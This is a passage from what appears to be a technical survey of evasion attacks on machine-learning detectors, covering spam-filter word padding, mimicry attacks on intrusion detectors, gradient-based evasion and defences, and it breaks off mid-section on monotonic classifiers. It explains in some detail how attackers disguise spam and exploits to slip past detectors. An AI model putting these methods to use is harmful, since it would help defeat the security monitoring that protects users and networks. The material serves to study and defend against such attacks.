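In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the earlier assumption that the spammer knows the filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 more sent to different users in the first week of May. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy (logistic regression), which also produces a list of weights and a threshold but learns the weights differently. The filters had almost 290,000 features, mostly words.

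Lowd and Meek set both filters' thresholds to give a false positive rate of 10%. No mail provider would accept such a rate, but some of these errors came from users who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam was. The filters were easier to beat when Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, so the 10% rate did not exaggerate the danger. This is as one would expect, since with a higher threshold, blocked spam needs a smaller drop in score to get through.

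To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any list of words whose weights add up to −1 is then enough to get half of the blocked spam through. The number of words needed depended on how the spammer chose them:

| Source of the added words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages, respectively |
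|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Never enough | Never enough | None |
| Frequent English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired. Most email was spam by then, and much of that spam contained random words, so a word picked at random was more likely to count against a message than for it. Adding common words worked, but only in quantities that would overwhelm an advertisement.

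For the third method, a spammer needs only a collection of ordinary English and a collection of spam, both of which were public. The spammer ranks words by how much more frequent they are in the ordinary English than in the spam. The figures of 112 and 149 are the best results from four sources of English, and the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. Reuters news articles gave the figure of 112 words for naive Bayes, but a spammer using the same articles would have needed 735 words against maximum entropy. Without feedback, a spammer would not know which source to use. The figures were also calculated from average weights, not by counting messages that got through.

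A spammer who can test messages against the filter doesn't have to guess which words will help. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is only just spam, because it differs by one word from a version the filter accepted. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this borderline message, one per test, and keeps every word that gets it accepted. To find the strongest of these good words, the spammer also adds a spammy word to the message and checks which good words still get it accepted.

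Sending test messages is more worthwhile for a spammer when more people share the filter. Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 test messages were reasonable if they got 10 million advertisements delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. That supports Graham's case for personal filters. But Lowd and Meek had too few labelled Hotmail messages per user to train personal filters, so they built one filter for everybody, the kind that makes test messages worthwhile.

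### Why the more accurate filter was easier to exploit

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But adding nine well-chosen words got half of its blocked spam through, while naive Bayes required 29.

The reason is that the two methods set their weights differently. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's counts alone. If ten related words tend to appear together, it counts what is partly the same evidence ten times, and no single word makes up much of the total. Maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible, so it can put a large weight on one informative word and little on the others. This improves its accuracy on ordinary mail but also leaves it with a few very powerful features. On Lowd and Meek's scale, the feature most indicative of legitimate mail had a weight of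 −0.63 in the maximum-entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes. Two features with a weight of −0.63 would get the median blocked message through the maximum-entropy filter.

The average innocent feature was about equally strong in both filters, at −0.023 and −0.024, so spammers who had to guess gained little from the powerful features. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat without feedback, but spammers who could test messages would find the powerful features. Which filter was safer therefore depended on whether spammers could get feedback, and comparing error rates on ordinary mail would not have shown this.

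Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by training the maximum-entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have made the filter more resistant, while making it less accurate on normal mail.

### How much a spammer can learn by asking

In their second paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek looked for mathematical guarantees. They assumed that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of them and sees only the resulting label. The attacker doesn't need a complete copy of the filter, only the smallest change that gets a particular message accepted, found with a number of queries that stays manageable as the number of features grows.

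For linear filters whose features can take any numerical value, an attacker can get as close as desired to the least disruptive change that gets a message past the filter. The attacker raises or lowers one feature until the label flips, pinpoints the value where it flips, and repeats this for each feature to learn the relative sizes of all the weights. The attacker then does best by changing only the feature that lowers the score most relative to the disruption.

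Words are harder to manipulate because each is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But an attacker doesn't need to determine this, because if all word changes count equally, a simple search always finds a way past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

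The search starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts, and counts every difference between it and the spam message as a change. The attacker undoes changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still accepts the result. Next, the attacker looks for single changes that can replace two existing ones. The search ends when neither step reduces the number of changes. The final disguise has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If one with fewer than half as many existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the current disguise combined, and the search would have found that swap.

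On the Hotmail filters, the search did better than its guarantee. In every setting, at least half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. With a list of 1,000 common English words to choose from, the median disguise took 34 changes and about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 queries against maximum entropy. The search could not start in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, because swapping words in the body of the message revealed no useful features. Lowd and Meek left these failed runs out of the other figures. They expected that an attacker could start again with another pair of messages.

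The filter also has to stay the same during thousands of queries, and the attacker has to see its decisions. Graham-Cumming thought it was trivial to stop such attacks by withholding delivery errors and blocking web bugs. That works for a filter on somebody's own computer, but not for a public mail service where the spammer has a test account.

### Retraining and its limits

In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) recalled that most filter authors had trusted Bayesian filters to fight spam for them, and complained that machine learning had instead become a cat-and-mouse game with spammers.

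Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. Spammers can get past a filter that looks for lists of unrelated words by hiding the words in a plausible paragraph copied from the web. A filter could also randomly misclassify messages that score near its threshold to confuse anyone testing it, but spammers can repeat each test and average the results, and ordinary users would suffer the extra errors.

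To test retraining, they padded spam with random words from a list of 1,000 good ones, stopping as soon as a message passed and giving up after 100 words. The strongest list reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maximum entropy. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages in which the spam was padded the same way, duplicating these messages to give them extra weight. On a fresh set of padded spam, naive Bayes blocked slightly more than it had before any attack, and maximum entropy was within 0.2% of its original level. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on normal spam.

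This impressive recovery was measured on padding from the same source as the padding in the retraining data. It shows that a filter can quickly unlearn words it has seen spammers use, but shows little about how the filter would handle the spammer's next list. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. As a rough comparison from their own figures, finding 100 good words often took fewer than 1,000 test messages, whereas the retraining set had 5,000 labelled ones. A large mail service easily receives that many labels, unlike a single user.

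### Judging the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, wanted a filter that would resist padding it had never seen. An ordinary filter lets innocent words in one part of a message cancel out a sales pitch in another. Their filter divides the message into parts, judges each part and treats the whole message as spam if any part is. If qⱼ is the probability that part j is spam, then:

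P(message is legitimate) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

A part full of legitimate-looking words has a factor close to 1, but it cannot raise the factor of the part with the sales pitch.

How well this works depends on how the filter divides the message. The simplest method cuts it in half, assuming that spammers add their words at the beginning or the end. Another method, split-term, ignores position and sorts the words into three groups: those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and those that are neutral. Any good words that a spammer adds are then separated from the words typical of spam.

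The researchers used 36,674 messages in order of date, trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch and left the other half alone. They set each filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged really were spam. The share of all spam caught changed as follows:

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
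| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half of the spam was unaltered, so the 50% for naive Bayes is roughly what one would expect if nearly every padded message got through. Yet only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used.

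Cutting messages in half failed once padding filled both halves, and a spammer could also defeat it by spreading the padding through the text. When Jorgensen and colleagues inserted three good words before and after every six words of the original, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Split-term was immune to this spreading because it does not use word positions.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tried retraining the filters on padded spam. When they added ten good words to half of the training spam, naive Bayes caught about a third more spam under the heaviest attack. When they added 30 or more, padding began to make a message easier to catch. They pointed out that this benefit depends on the good words in the training and test messages coming from the same list, as they did in this experiment. Split-term needed no padded examples, and its results under the heaviest attack got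 about 5% worse with the ten-word version of the training data.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the training data and the list of features, adding every good word among those features to all of the spam. Split-term still caught 74% of the spam, while the three ordinary filters each caught less than 6%, but nearly a quarter of the messages split-term flagged were now legitimate. The researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

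A filter can resist added words by ignoring innocent words. When the researchers removed the neutral and legitimate groups from split-term, padding had no effect on it, but the filter then caught no more than 75.7% of spam even without an attack. Filters rely heavily on innocent words to recognise legitimate mail, so a filter that ignores them must either block more of that mail or let more spam through.

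## Disguising attacks as normal behaviour, 2002–2010

In the early 2000s, anomaly detectors looked like the answer to unknown attacks because they didn't need examples of attacks to detect new ones. Attackers had just learned to mass-produce variants with "polymorphic" toolkits, which could encrypt every copy of an attack with a different key so that the copies had no long string in common for a signature to match. But Fogla, Sharif and colleagues pointed out in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006) that these tools made the copies look different from each other without making them look normal, so an anomaly detector could catch a copy that nobody had seen before.

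A detector measures only a few properties of what it monitors. If an attack has ordinary values for those properties, the detector does not flag it as an anomaly, however much damage the attack does.

### Imitating a program's system calls

The first detailed demonstration concerned detectors that run on a single computer and monitor its programs. A program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file, uses the network or starts another program. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed recording the order of a program's system calls during normal use. Their detector stores every run of six consecutive calls in a database and later counts new runs that are missing from it. If an intruder hijacks a mail program and makes it write to a file, wait for network connections and start a new process, several of the resulting runs will be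 missing from the database.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) studied pH, a descendant of this design and the only such detector whose source code Wagner and Soto could get. pH records which system calls a program makes but ignores the details, such as which file the program opens and whether the call succeeds. An intruder can therefore make a call that is bound to fail, such as a request to open a file that doesn't exist. The call has no effect, but pH records it like any other. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as padding like this.

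Suppose a simpler detector stores pairs of calls and has seen open–read, read–write and write–close. An attack that opens a file and writes to it produces the unfamiliar pair open–write. If the intruder reads zero bytes in between, the sequence becomes open, read, write, and both pairs are familiar.

Wagner and Soto turned the search for such disguises into a precise problem. Let A be the set of all call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the intruder's goal, with any amount of padding. A mimicry attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap:

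A ∩ M ≠ ∅

With pH, the previous five calls determine which calls can come next without a mismatch. A can therefore be drawn as a map in which each point is a list of five calls and each arrow is a permitted next call. M can be drawn the same way, and a program can search both maps at once for a route that reaches the goal. In Wagner and Soto's tests, the search took less than a second.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file-transfer server during two days of large downloads, and chose a published attack on that server more or less at random. pH caught the original attack, and padding alone could not hide it because three of its calls never appeared in the server's normal sequences. They then changed the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command prompt for the intruder. The search now found a sequence of about 135 calls, of which eight carried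 out the attack and the rest were padding. Every run of calls in it had appeared in training, so pH would have missed it at any threshold.

Wagner and Soto checked the sequence by running it through a stricter detector related to pH, but never built it into a working attack. They also assumed that the intruder could take over the server without making an unusual call, and could predict the database by training a copy of the detector on a similar machine. Both assumptions are plausible, but Wagner and Soto tested only one attack on one program, and said themselves that this showed a risk without measuring it.

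They advised designers to monitor the details of each call and whether it failed. More recent detectors use much more context, and many build a provenance graph, a record of which programs, files and network connections acted on which others. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues attacked five of these detectors with more than 100 attack graphs and evaded every detector every time by surrounding the unchanged attack with copies of legitimate activity. This worked because the detectors compress a huge graph before classifying it, for example into counts of small neighbourhoods, and an intruder who can start any number of extra processes can change those counts.

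Some newer detectors seem harder to fool this way. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban note that disguises based only on how often events occur are less effective against detectors that also model the order and context of events. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that its detector's performance stayed stable under the attack code published by Goyal and colleagues. But that code was written to fool other detectors, so the test provides little evidence of how ProvAgent would perform against an intruder who studies it. A review of host-based detection, *SoK* (2026), concludes that neither learned detectors nor rules were robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated.

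### Matching the byte counts of normal traffic

Detectors on busy networks have to make do with simpler measurements. PAYL, the detector that Fogla and colleagues attacked, counts how often each possible byte value occurs in the content of a packet. It keeps a separate profile for each packet length. If f(x) is the average frequency of byte x in normal traffic, σ(x) its standard deviation and α a small constant that prevents division by zero, a packet's anomaly score is:

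score = Σ |frequency of x in the packet − f(x)| / (σ(x) + α)

Web requests consist mostly of printable characters, while the machine code in an attack contains many unprintable bytes, so it gets a high anomaly score. Encrypting the code in the usual way doesn't help because the result looks random, unlike a normal request.

Fogla and colleagues disguised attacks differently, by replacing each byte with one that is common in normal traffic. They matched the attack's most frequent bytes to the most frequent bytes in normal traffic, then added padding to correct the remaining differences. In this invented example, normal traffic contains only the letters e, t, a and o, and the 40-character attack consists of x, q and z.

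| Letter | Share of normal traffic | Original attack | After substitution | Padding | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 40% | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 (40%) |
| t | 30% | 0 | 12 | 3 | 15 (30%) |
| a | 20% | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 (20%) |
| o | 10% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 (10%) |
| x | 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0% | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most overused letter determines how much padding the attacker needs. After substitution, e makes up 50% of the message instead of the normal 40%, so the attacker has to pad the message to 50/40, or 1.25, times its length to bring e back to 40%. The padded message has the normal letter frequencies, so its score is zero. A real attack also has to include the instructions for reversing the substitution, which the attacker cannot disguise in the same way, so real scores stay above zero.

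For the test, the researchers collected about 15 days of web traffic entering their university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days and gave the attacker the last day. The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets of a given length to produce a stable imitation of PAYL's profile.

The baseline was the same attack disguised with CLET, an existing tool that adds padding but does not substitute bytes. PAYL could catch every CLET version with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The new disguise evaded PAYL at that setting and at much stricter ones if the attacker split the attack into enough packets, which left more room for padding in each.

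| PAYL's false positive rate | Packets needed, 418 bytes each | 730 bytes each | 1,460 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

No operator could live with a detector that flags a tenth of normal traffic, and even that setting did not stop the attack.

A version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes did only slightly better. It gave both the disguised packets and normal packets higher scores, so the threshold had to rise. Finding a substitution that produces only normal pairs is NP-complete, but as with the spam filters, an approximate solution was enough for the attacker.

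The scenario assumes that the attacker already controls a computer that exchanges traffic with the target and knows which detector protects it, though not the detector's exact threshold. The researchers tested the disguise with only one attack and only on the first version of PAYL. They expected it to work on the improved version too but did not try it. The disguise covers only the byte counts, so a detector that looks for executable code inside packets might still find the attack.

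Fogla and colleagues suggested making the profile harder to guess. A detector could count pairs of bytes separated by a distance chosen at random during training. If it used several such models with different distances, an attacker would have to get past all of them without knowing the distances. Early results were promising, but each extra model adds to the detector's workload.

### Why so few networks used anomaly detectors

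By 2010 researchers had proposed many anomaly detectors, but hardly anyone ran one on a working network. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning worked so much better for recommending products, reading scanned text and filtering spam than for detecting intrusions. Most of the reasons they gave would apply even if no attacker tried to evade a detector.

The title refers to the assumption that the training data covers every kind of input a model will receive. Machine learning is good at recognising inputs similar to its training data, and there is plenty of spam to train a spam filter on. An anomaly detector has to treat everything outside its training data as suspicious, which works only if that data covers nearly all normal activity.

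Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation does almost no harm, and a spelling checker can correct a misread letter in scanned text. But each false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Axelsson had already shown how low the false positive rate must be when attacks are rare.

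Sommer and Paxson's third point is what they call the semantic gap. An alarm means that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Heavy file-sharing traffic may be a breach of policy at a company and normal at a university, and the traffic alone does not show which it is. A new backup system that copies files all night is also an anomaly, though a harmless one. Mimicry exploits the same gap, because its attacks are harmful without being unusual.

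Normal traffic also varies far more than people tend to expect. Even on one network, the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change enormously within seconds or hours. Averages over longer periods are steadier, but a brief attack may not show up in them. In the traffic that Fogla and colleagues collected, new byte pairs were still appearing after four million packets, which shows how hard it is to learn everything normal. A detector that tolerates all this variety is easier for an attacker to evade.

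Finally, researchers had little data for testing their detectors. Organisations rarely share traffic because it contains private information, and the best-known public datasets contained simulated traffic from 1998 and 1999. Good results on these datasets were weak evidence that a detector would work on a real network in 2010.

Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for machine learning in intrusion detection. They recommended choosing narrow tasks, stating clearly which attacks a detector is meant to catch, and explaining why it catches some and misses others. They considered deliberate evasion a smaller worry for most sites, since tailoring an attack to a learned model takes effort and most attackers were not after a particular victim. That was a reasonable judgement about the attackers of the time, but it becomes less so as tailoring attacks gets easier to automate.

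The gap between research and use has persisted. *ORTHRUS* (2025) notes that industry remains reluctant to adopt recent provenance-graph detectors despite their reported near-perfect accuracy.

### Detectors that reconstruct traffic

Later anomaly detectors replaced simple counts with neural networks. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If it has trained only on normal traffic, it should rebuild normal traffic well and anything else badly. For n features x₁ to xₙ and their reconstructions y₁ to yₙ, the usual measure of the error is:

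RMSE = √[Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n]

The best-known example is *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018), a NIDS designed to run on cheap routers. For each packet, Kitsune computes more than 100 statistics about recent traffic. It divides them among several small autoencoders, and a final autoencoder learns how their errors normally relate. The simplest threshold is the largest error from training. Because Kitsune treats all traffic during training as harmless, it may learn the activity of an intruder already in the network as normal.

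Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network of household devices and PCs, one of which they infected with the Mirai malware. Kitsune trained on the first million packets of each recording, and its detection was comparable to that of methods that could go through the data repeatedly. Surveillance cameras do much the same thing all day, so monitoring them was the kind of narrow task that Sommer and Paxson had recommended. The results are weaker evidence of how well Kitsune would work on an office network.

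As with PAYL, the attacker has to disguise the attack, here as traffic that the autoencoder rebuilds well. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) used gradient methods, which calculate from the model which changes will affect its output most. They reported that changing as few as 1.38 features on average could fool Kitsune's model. But they attacked in feature space, and a real attacker could hardly change one of Kitsune's statistics alone, because many of them describe the same packets over different periods.

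An attack called PANDA encodes 235 packets as the rows of a black-and-white image, uses a gradient method to adjust only the parts that represent the time between packets, and converts the image back into traffic. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) built two extra detectors to catch it. One measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the timing columns of the image, where PANDA makes its changes. The other is a small autoencoder trained only on normal timing data.

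They tested both on recordings of smart TVs, cameras and other household devices, with half of the samples disguised by PANDA:

| Detector | Disguised samples | Missed | Clean samples | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the timing columns | 39,058 | 111 | 39,058 | 2 |
| Timing autoencoder | 1,342 | 19 | 1,342 | 1 |

Some individual results were worse than the totals. On one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of disguised port scans, which look for open entry points, and 24% of disguised service scans, which look for the software behind them.

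A bigger problem is that the disguise was mostly lost when the traffic was converted into packets. Saved packets need timestamps that move forward and are in whole microseconds. After these adjustments, the autoencoder's error returned to nearly its level for the undisguised attack. The first detector was tested on images in memory, before this conversion. The second was tested on the saved packets, so the original autoencoder might have flagged much of what it caught anyway.

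Bunzel and Siwakoti also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the two extra detectors. These use only timing because PANDA changes only timing. They acknowledged that an attacker could change other parts of the packets instead, or optimise the disguise against the extra detectors directly, but left tests of such an attacker for future work.

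## Computing the evasion, and training against it, from 2013

Lowd and Meek's guarantees covered linear filters, which give each word a fixed weight. In many later detectors, the effect of adding a word depends on what else is in the message. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of calculation. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and that boundary can be curved. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described an attack, first presented in 2013, for any detector whose score changes smoothly with its features.

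### Following the slope of the score

Let x⁰ be the features of a malicious input and g(x) the detector's score, with the threshold at zero, so that the detector flags anything that scores zero or more. The attacker solves this problem:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures how much the attacker has changed the input, for example the number of altered words, and d_max is the most the attacker can change it. Earlier attacks looked for the smallest change that got a message past the filter. Biggio and colleagues objected that a defender can stop such a message by moving the threshold slightly. Their attacker instead changes the input by as much as d_max allows to get the lowest possible score.

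The search uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score rises as each feature rises. At each step, the attacker moves a short distance in the direction opposite the gradient. If the step exceeds the limit on changes, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point. The search stops when further steps bring no real improvement.

Suppose a filter counts the sales words (x₁) and work words (x₂) in a message and calculates a score, g = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 1. A spam message with five sales words and one work word scores 2.4. The gradient is (0.8, −0.6), so the score falls fastest if the attacker removes four sales words for every three work words they add.

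| Position | Sales words | Work words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 5 | 1 | 2.40 |
| One step down the slope | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.40 |
| Three steps down the slope | 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.60 |
| One step, with a pull towards legitimate mail | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.44 |

After three steps the message passes. Word counts are whole numbers, though, so a real message can't contain 4.2 sales words. For features like these, the attacker makes the single change that best fits the gradient, which here means removing one sales word.

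The last row of the table involves an extra term. Following the slope can lead to combinations of features that never occurred in the training data. The detector's score there is close to arbitrary, and it may also be flat, which leaves the search with nothing to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore reward the search for staying near known legitimate samples x₁ to xₙ:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

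The function k is largest when x coincides with a legitimate sample and shrinks as x moves away from it. The value of h determines how quickly k shrinks, and λ sets the term's weight. Biggio and colleagues call this term the mimicry component, after attacks such as the one Fogla and colleagues used on PAYL.

In the example, suppose the attacker has one legitimate message, with five sales words and six work words, which pulls the search towards more work words. If the pull is about half as strong as the slope (0.47 to 1), one step leads to 4.4 sales words and 1.8 work words, with a score of 1.44. That is slightly worse for the attacker than the 1.40 reached without the pull, so the attacker may need more changes, but the search stays where the score is more reliable.

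Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on malicious-PDF detectors that used counts of about 100 keywords describing a file's structure as features. Removing an object from a PDF can break it, but adding one is easy, so they allowed only additions. They used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and set each detector to a false positive rate of 0.5%.

A linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker keeps adding the most useful keyword until its count reaches the maximum, then moves on to the next. An SVM with a curved boundary took more added keywords to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust only because their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the search could hardly start. With the mimicry component, the attack worked on them too.

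### Attacking a copy

An outsider usually can't calculate the gradient of somebody else's detector. Biggio and colleagues gave such an attacker 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on, and let the attacker query the target to label them. The attacker then trained a surrogate detector on these files and used it to plan attacks, which worked only slightly less often than attacks planned with full knowledge of the target. Using the files' true labels gave similar results because the target classified nearly all of them correctly, so an attacker who already has labelled files might not need to query the target.

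But the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data, so an attacker who has to gather files elsewhere may build a less accurate copy.

A surrogate's slope only has to point in roughly the same direction as the target's. Suppose the attacker's copy of the two-feature filter has weights of 0.6 and −0.8 instead of 0.8 and −0.6. After one and a half steps down the copy's slope, the message scores −0.3 on the copy but still 0.96 on the real filter, which blocks it. After three steps it scores −1.8 on the copy and −0.48 on the real filter, and it passes. This is another reason to aim for the lowest score. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a message that only just evades the surrogate will rarely evade the target.

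### Why "too small to notice" is the wrong limit

At about the same time, image-recognition researchers were finding similar weaknesses in neural networks, which could misclassify a picture after very slight changes to its pixels. These altered pictures became known as adversarial examples, and much of the later research was about whether a model could withstand any change too small for a person to notice.

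That is a poor standard for spam. The recipient never sees the original message, so a spammer can add three paragraphs as long as the result still persuades somebody to click. Usually nobody is looking at network traffic, but changing a single byte can stop an attack from working. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) compares adding unused content to a program with adding pixels outside the visible part of a picture. The attacker can add as much of this content as they like.

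A detector that withstands every tiny change may therefore still fail against ordinary padding. For spam and traffic, the limit d_max has to reflect how much a change hurts the attacker and whether the changed input still works. Biggio and colleagues suggest counting changed words for spam. That count is easy to calculate but crude, because it treats replacing "pills", which may lose the spammer sales, the same as adding "meeting", which does the spammer almost no harm.

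### Training on attacked examples

The most direct defence is to attack the detector during training and teach it the right answers. Adversarial training does this by solving two problems at once:

min over θ of Σ [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(θ; x′, y) ]

θ stands for the detector's parameters, y for the correct label, and A(x) for every version of x that the attacker could produce. The inner maximisation finds the version that the current detector gets most wrong. The outer minimisation adjusts the detector to reduce those errors. Training alternates between the two, so the attacks must be recomputed for each round of learning. Legitimate senders don't try to evade the filter, so for a legitimate message A(x) contains only the message itself.

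Training on evasive spam can make the two-feature filter block legitimate mail. If the spammer adds five work words to the original advertisement, it has five sales words and six work words, the same counts as the legitimate message in the earlier example. A filter trained to block the padded advertisement will also block that message, and no adjustment of the weights can separate the two because their counts are identical. The designer has to let the spam through, block the legitimate message, or measure something else.

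*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that in earlier studies, retraining on files altered to evade detection drastically increased false positives. The paper proposes training against a smaller set of changes, measured with a distance designed for the structure of PDF files. This keeps false positives low but guarantees robustness only against those changes.

The designer also has to guess A(x) correctly, and Lowd and Meek's retrained filters had been tested only against padding from a word list known in advance. Knowledgeable attackers have had more success against this family of defences. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) lists retraining among several defences that their designers had tested only on images and against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later defeated.

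### Choosing features that are hard to exploit

Developers often reduce thousands of possible words to a few hundred so that a filter runs faster. They normally choose the words that give the best accuracy on ordinary mail. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can make evasion easier, because the attacker may have fewer words to change. They proposed choosing a set of features θ that maximises:

G(θ) + λS(θ)

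G is the filter's accuracy without an attack, S is the average number of words a spammer must change to get a blocked message through, and λ is the weight given to S. The selection starts with no words. It tries adding each candidate word in turn, training a filter and attacking it each time, and keeps the word that gives the highest G + λS. It then repeats this to choose the next word.

They tested this on the TREC 2007 collection, which has 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. A preliminary selection left 500 words to choose from. In each of five runs, they trained a linear SVM on 2,500 messages and tested it on another 2,500, at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker could add or disguise up to 20 words.

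Without an attack, there was no statistically significant difference between the new selection and the usual one. Under attack, the new selection always caught significantly more spam, whether the attacker knew the finished filter completely or had trained a surrogate on 500 messages. But the new selection only slowed attackers down. Even with only the surrogate, an attacker who knew which words the filter used could still get a message through almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

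The other drawback is computing time. Choosing 100 words out of 500 this way means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets, and training and attacking several filters for each one. Ordinary selection of this type evaluates as many sets but skips the attacks. Zhang and colleagues considered the extra time acceptable because developers can do this work before the filter goes into service.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the evenness of a filter's weights could replace a simulated attack as a measure of resistance, since evenness is much quicker to calculate. The weakness of Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter had suggested that evenly spread weights should make a filter harder to evade. But across 200 trained linear classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes an attacker needed. The researchers suggest this is because evenness takes no account of the messages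 themselves. Each classifier had only 200 training samples, so the result may not hold for large filters, but it is a good reason to measure evasion directly.

### Changing the detector at random

An attacker who studies a fixed detector can expect it to treat the next message the same way. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, tried to make the detector less predictable. They started from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each run an input through a series of tests and then vote on its class. Although the trees train on different random samples, they tend to test the same features. In a forest of 100 trees trained to recognise spam, 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 trees.

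During training, Yang and Chen penalised features that an attacker could exploit easily, so that the trees relied on a wider range of features. They then grouped similar trees, and for each new input the detector picked a few trees at random from every group to vote.

The tests used 45,390 network connections from Kyoto University and 4,601 email messages. The attacker probed the detector to learn which features mattered, then replaced each one's value in turn with its average in harmless inputs.

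| Test | Ordinary random forest | Randomised version |
|---|---|---|
| Email: attacks that succeed with up to 4 changed features | 64% | 35% |
| Traffic: attacks that succeed with up to 3 changed features | 95% | 55% |
| Email: average changes needed | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Traffic: average changes needed | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The randomised version caught nearly as many unaltered attacks as the ordinary forest did. But Yang and Chen report only that false positive rates stayed below 10%. That limit is far too loose for most mail filters, let alone an intrusion detector that looks for rare attacks.

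They also tested attackers who knew every tree in the collection. These attackers did better against all the detectors, though the randomised version was still the most robust in most cases. However, the attackers used the same simple probing method as before, with more examples to learn from. A search designed to beat most random selections at once would be a tougher test. The experiment also changed features directly, although some traffic features are hard for an outsider to set independently.

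Randomness is especially weak against bulk mail. If a disguised advertisement gets past one in three random selections of trees, at least one of three copies will get through about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). A spammer who sends millions of copies doesn't need to know which ones will pass.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

All these defences make padding harder, but a detector can also rule it out mathematically. A detector is monotonic if increasing any feature can never lower its score:

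if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then g(x) ≤ g(x′)

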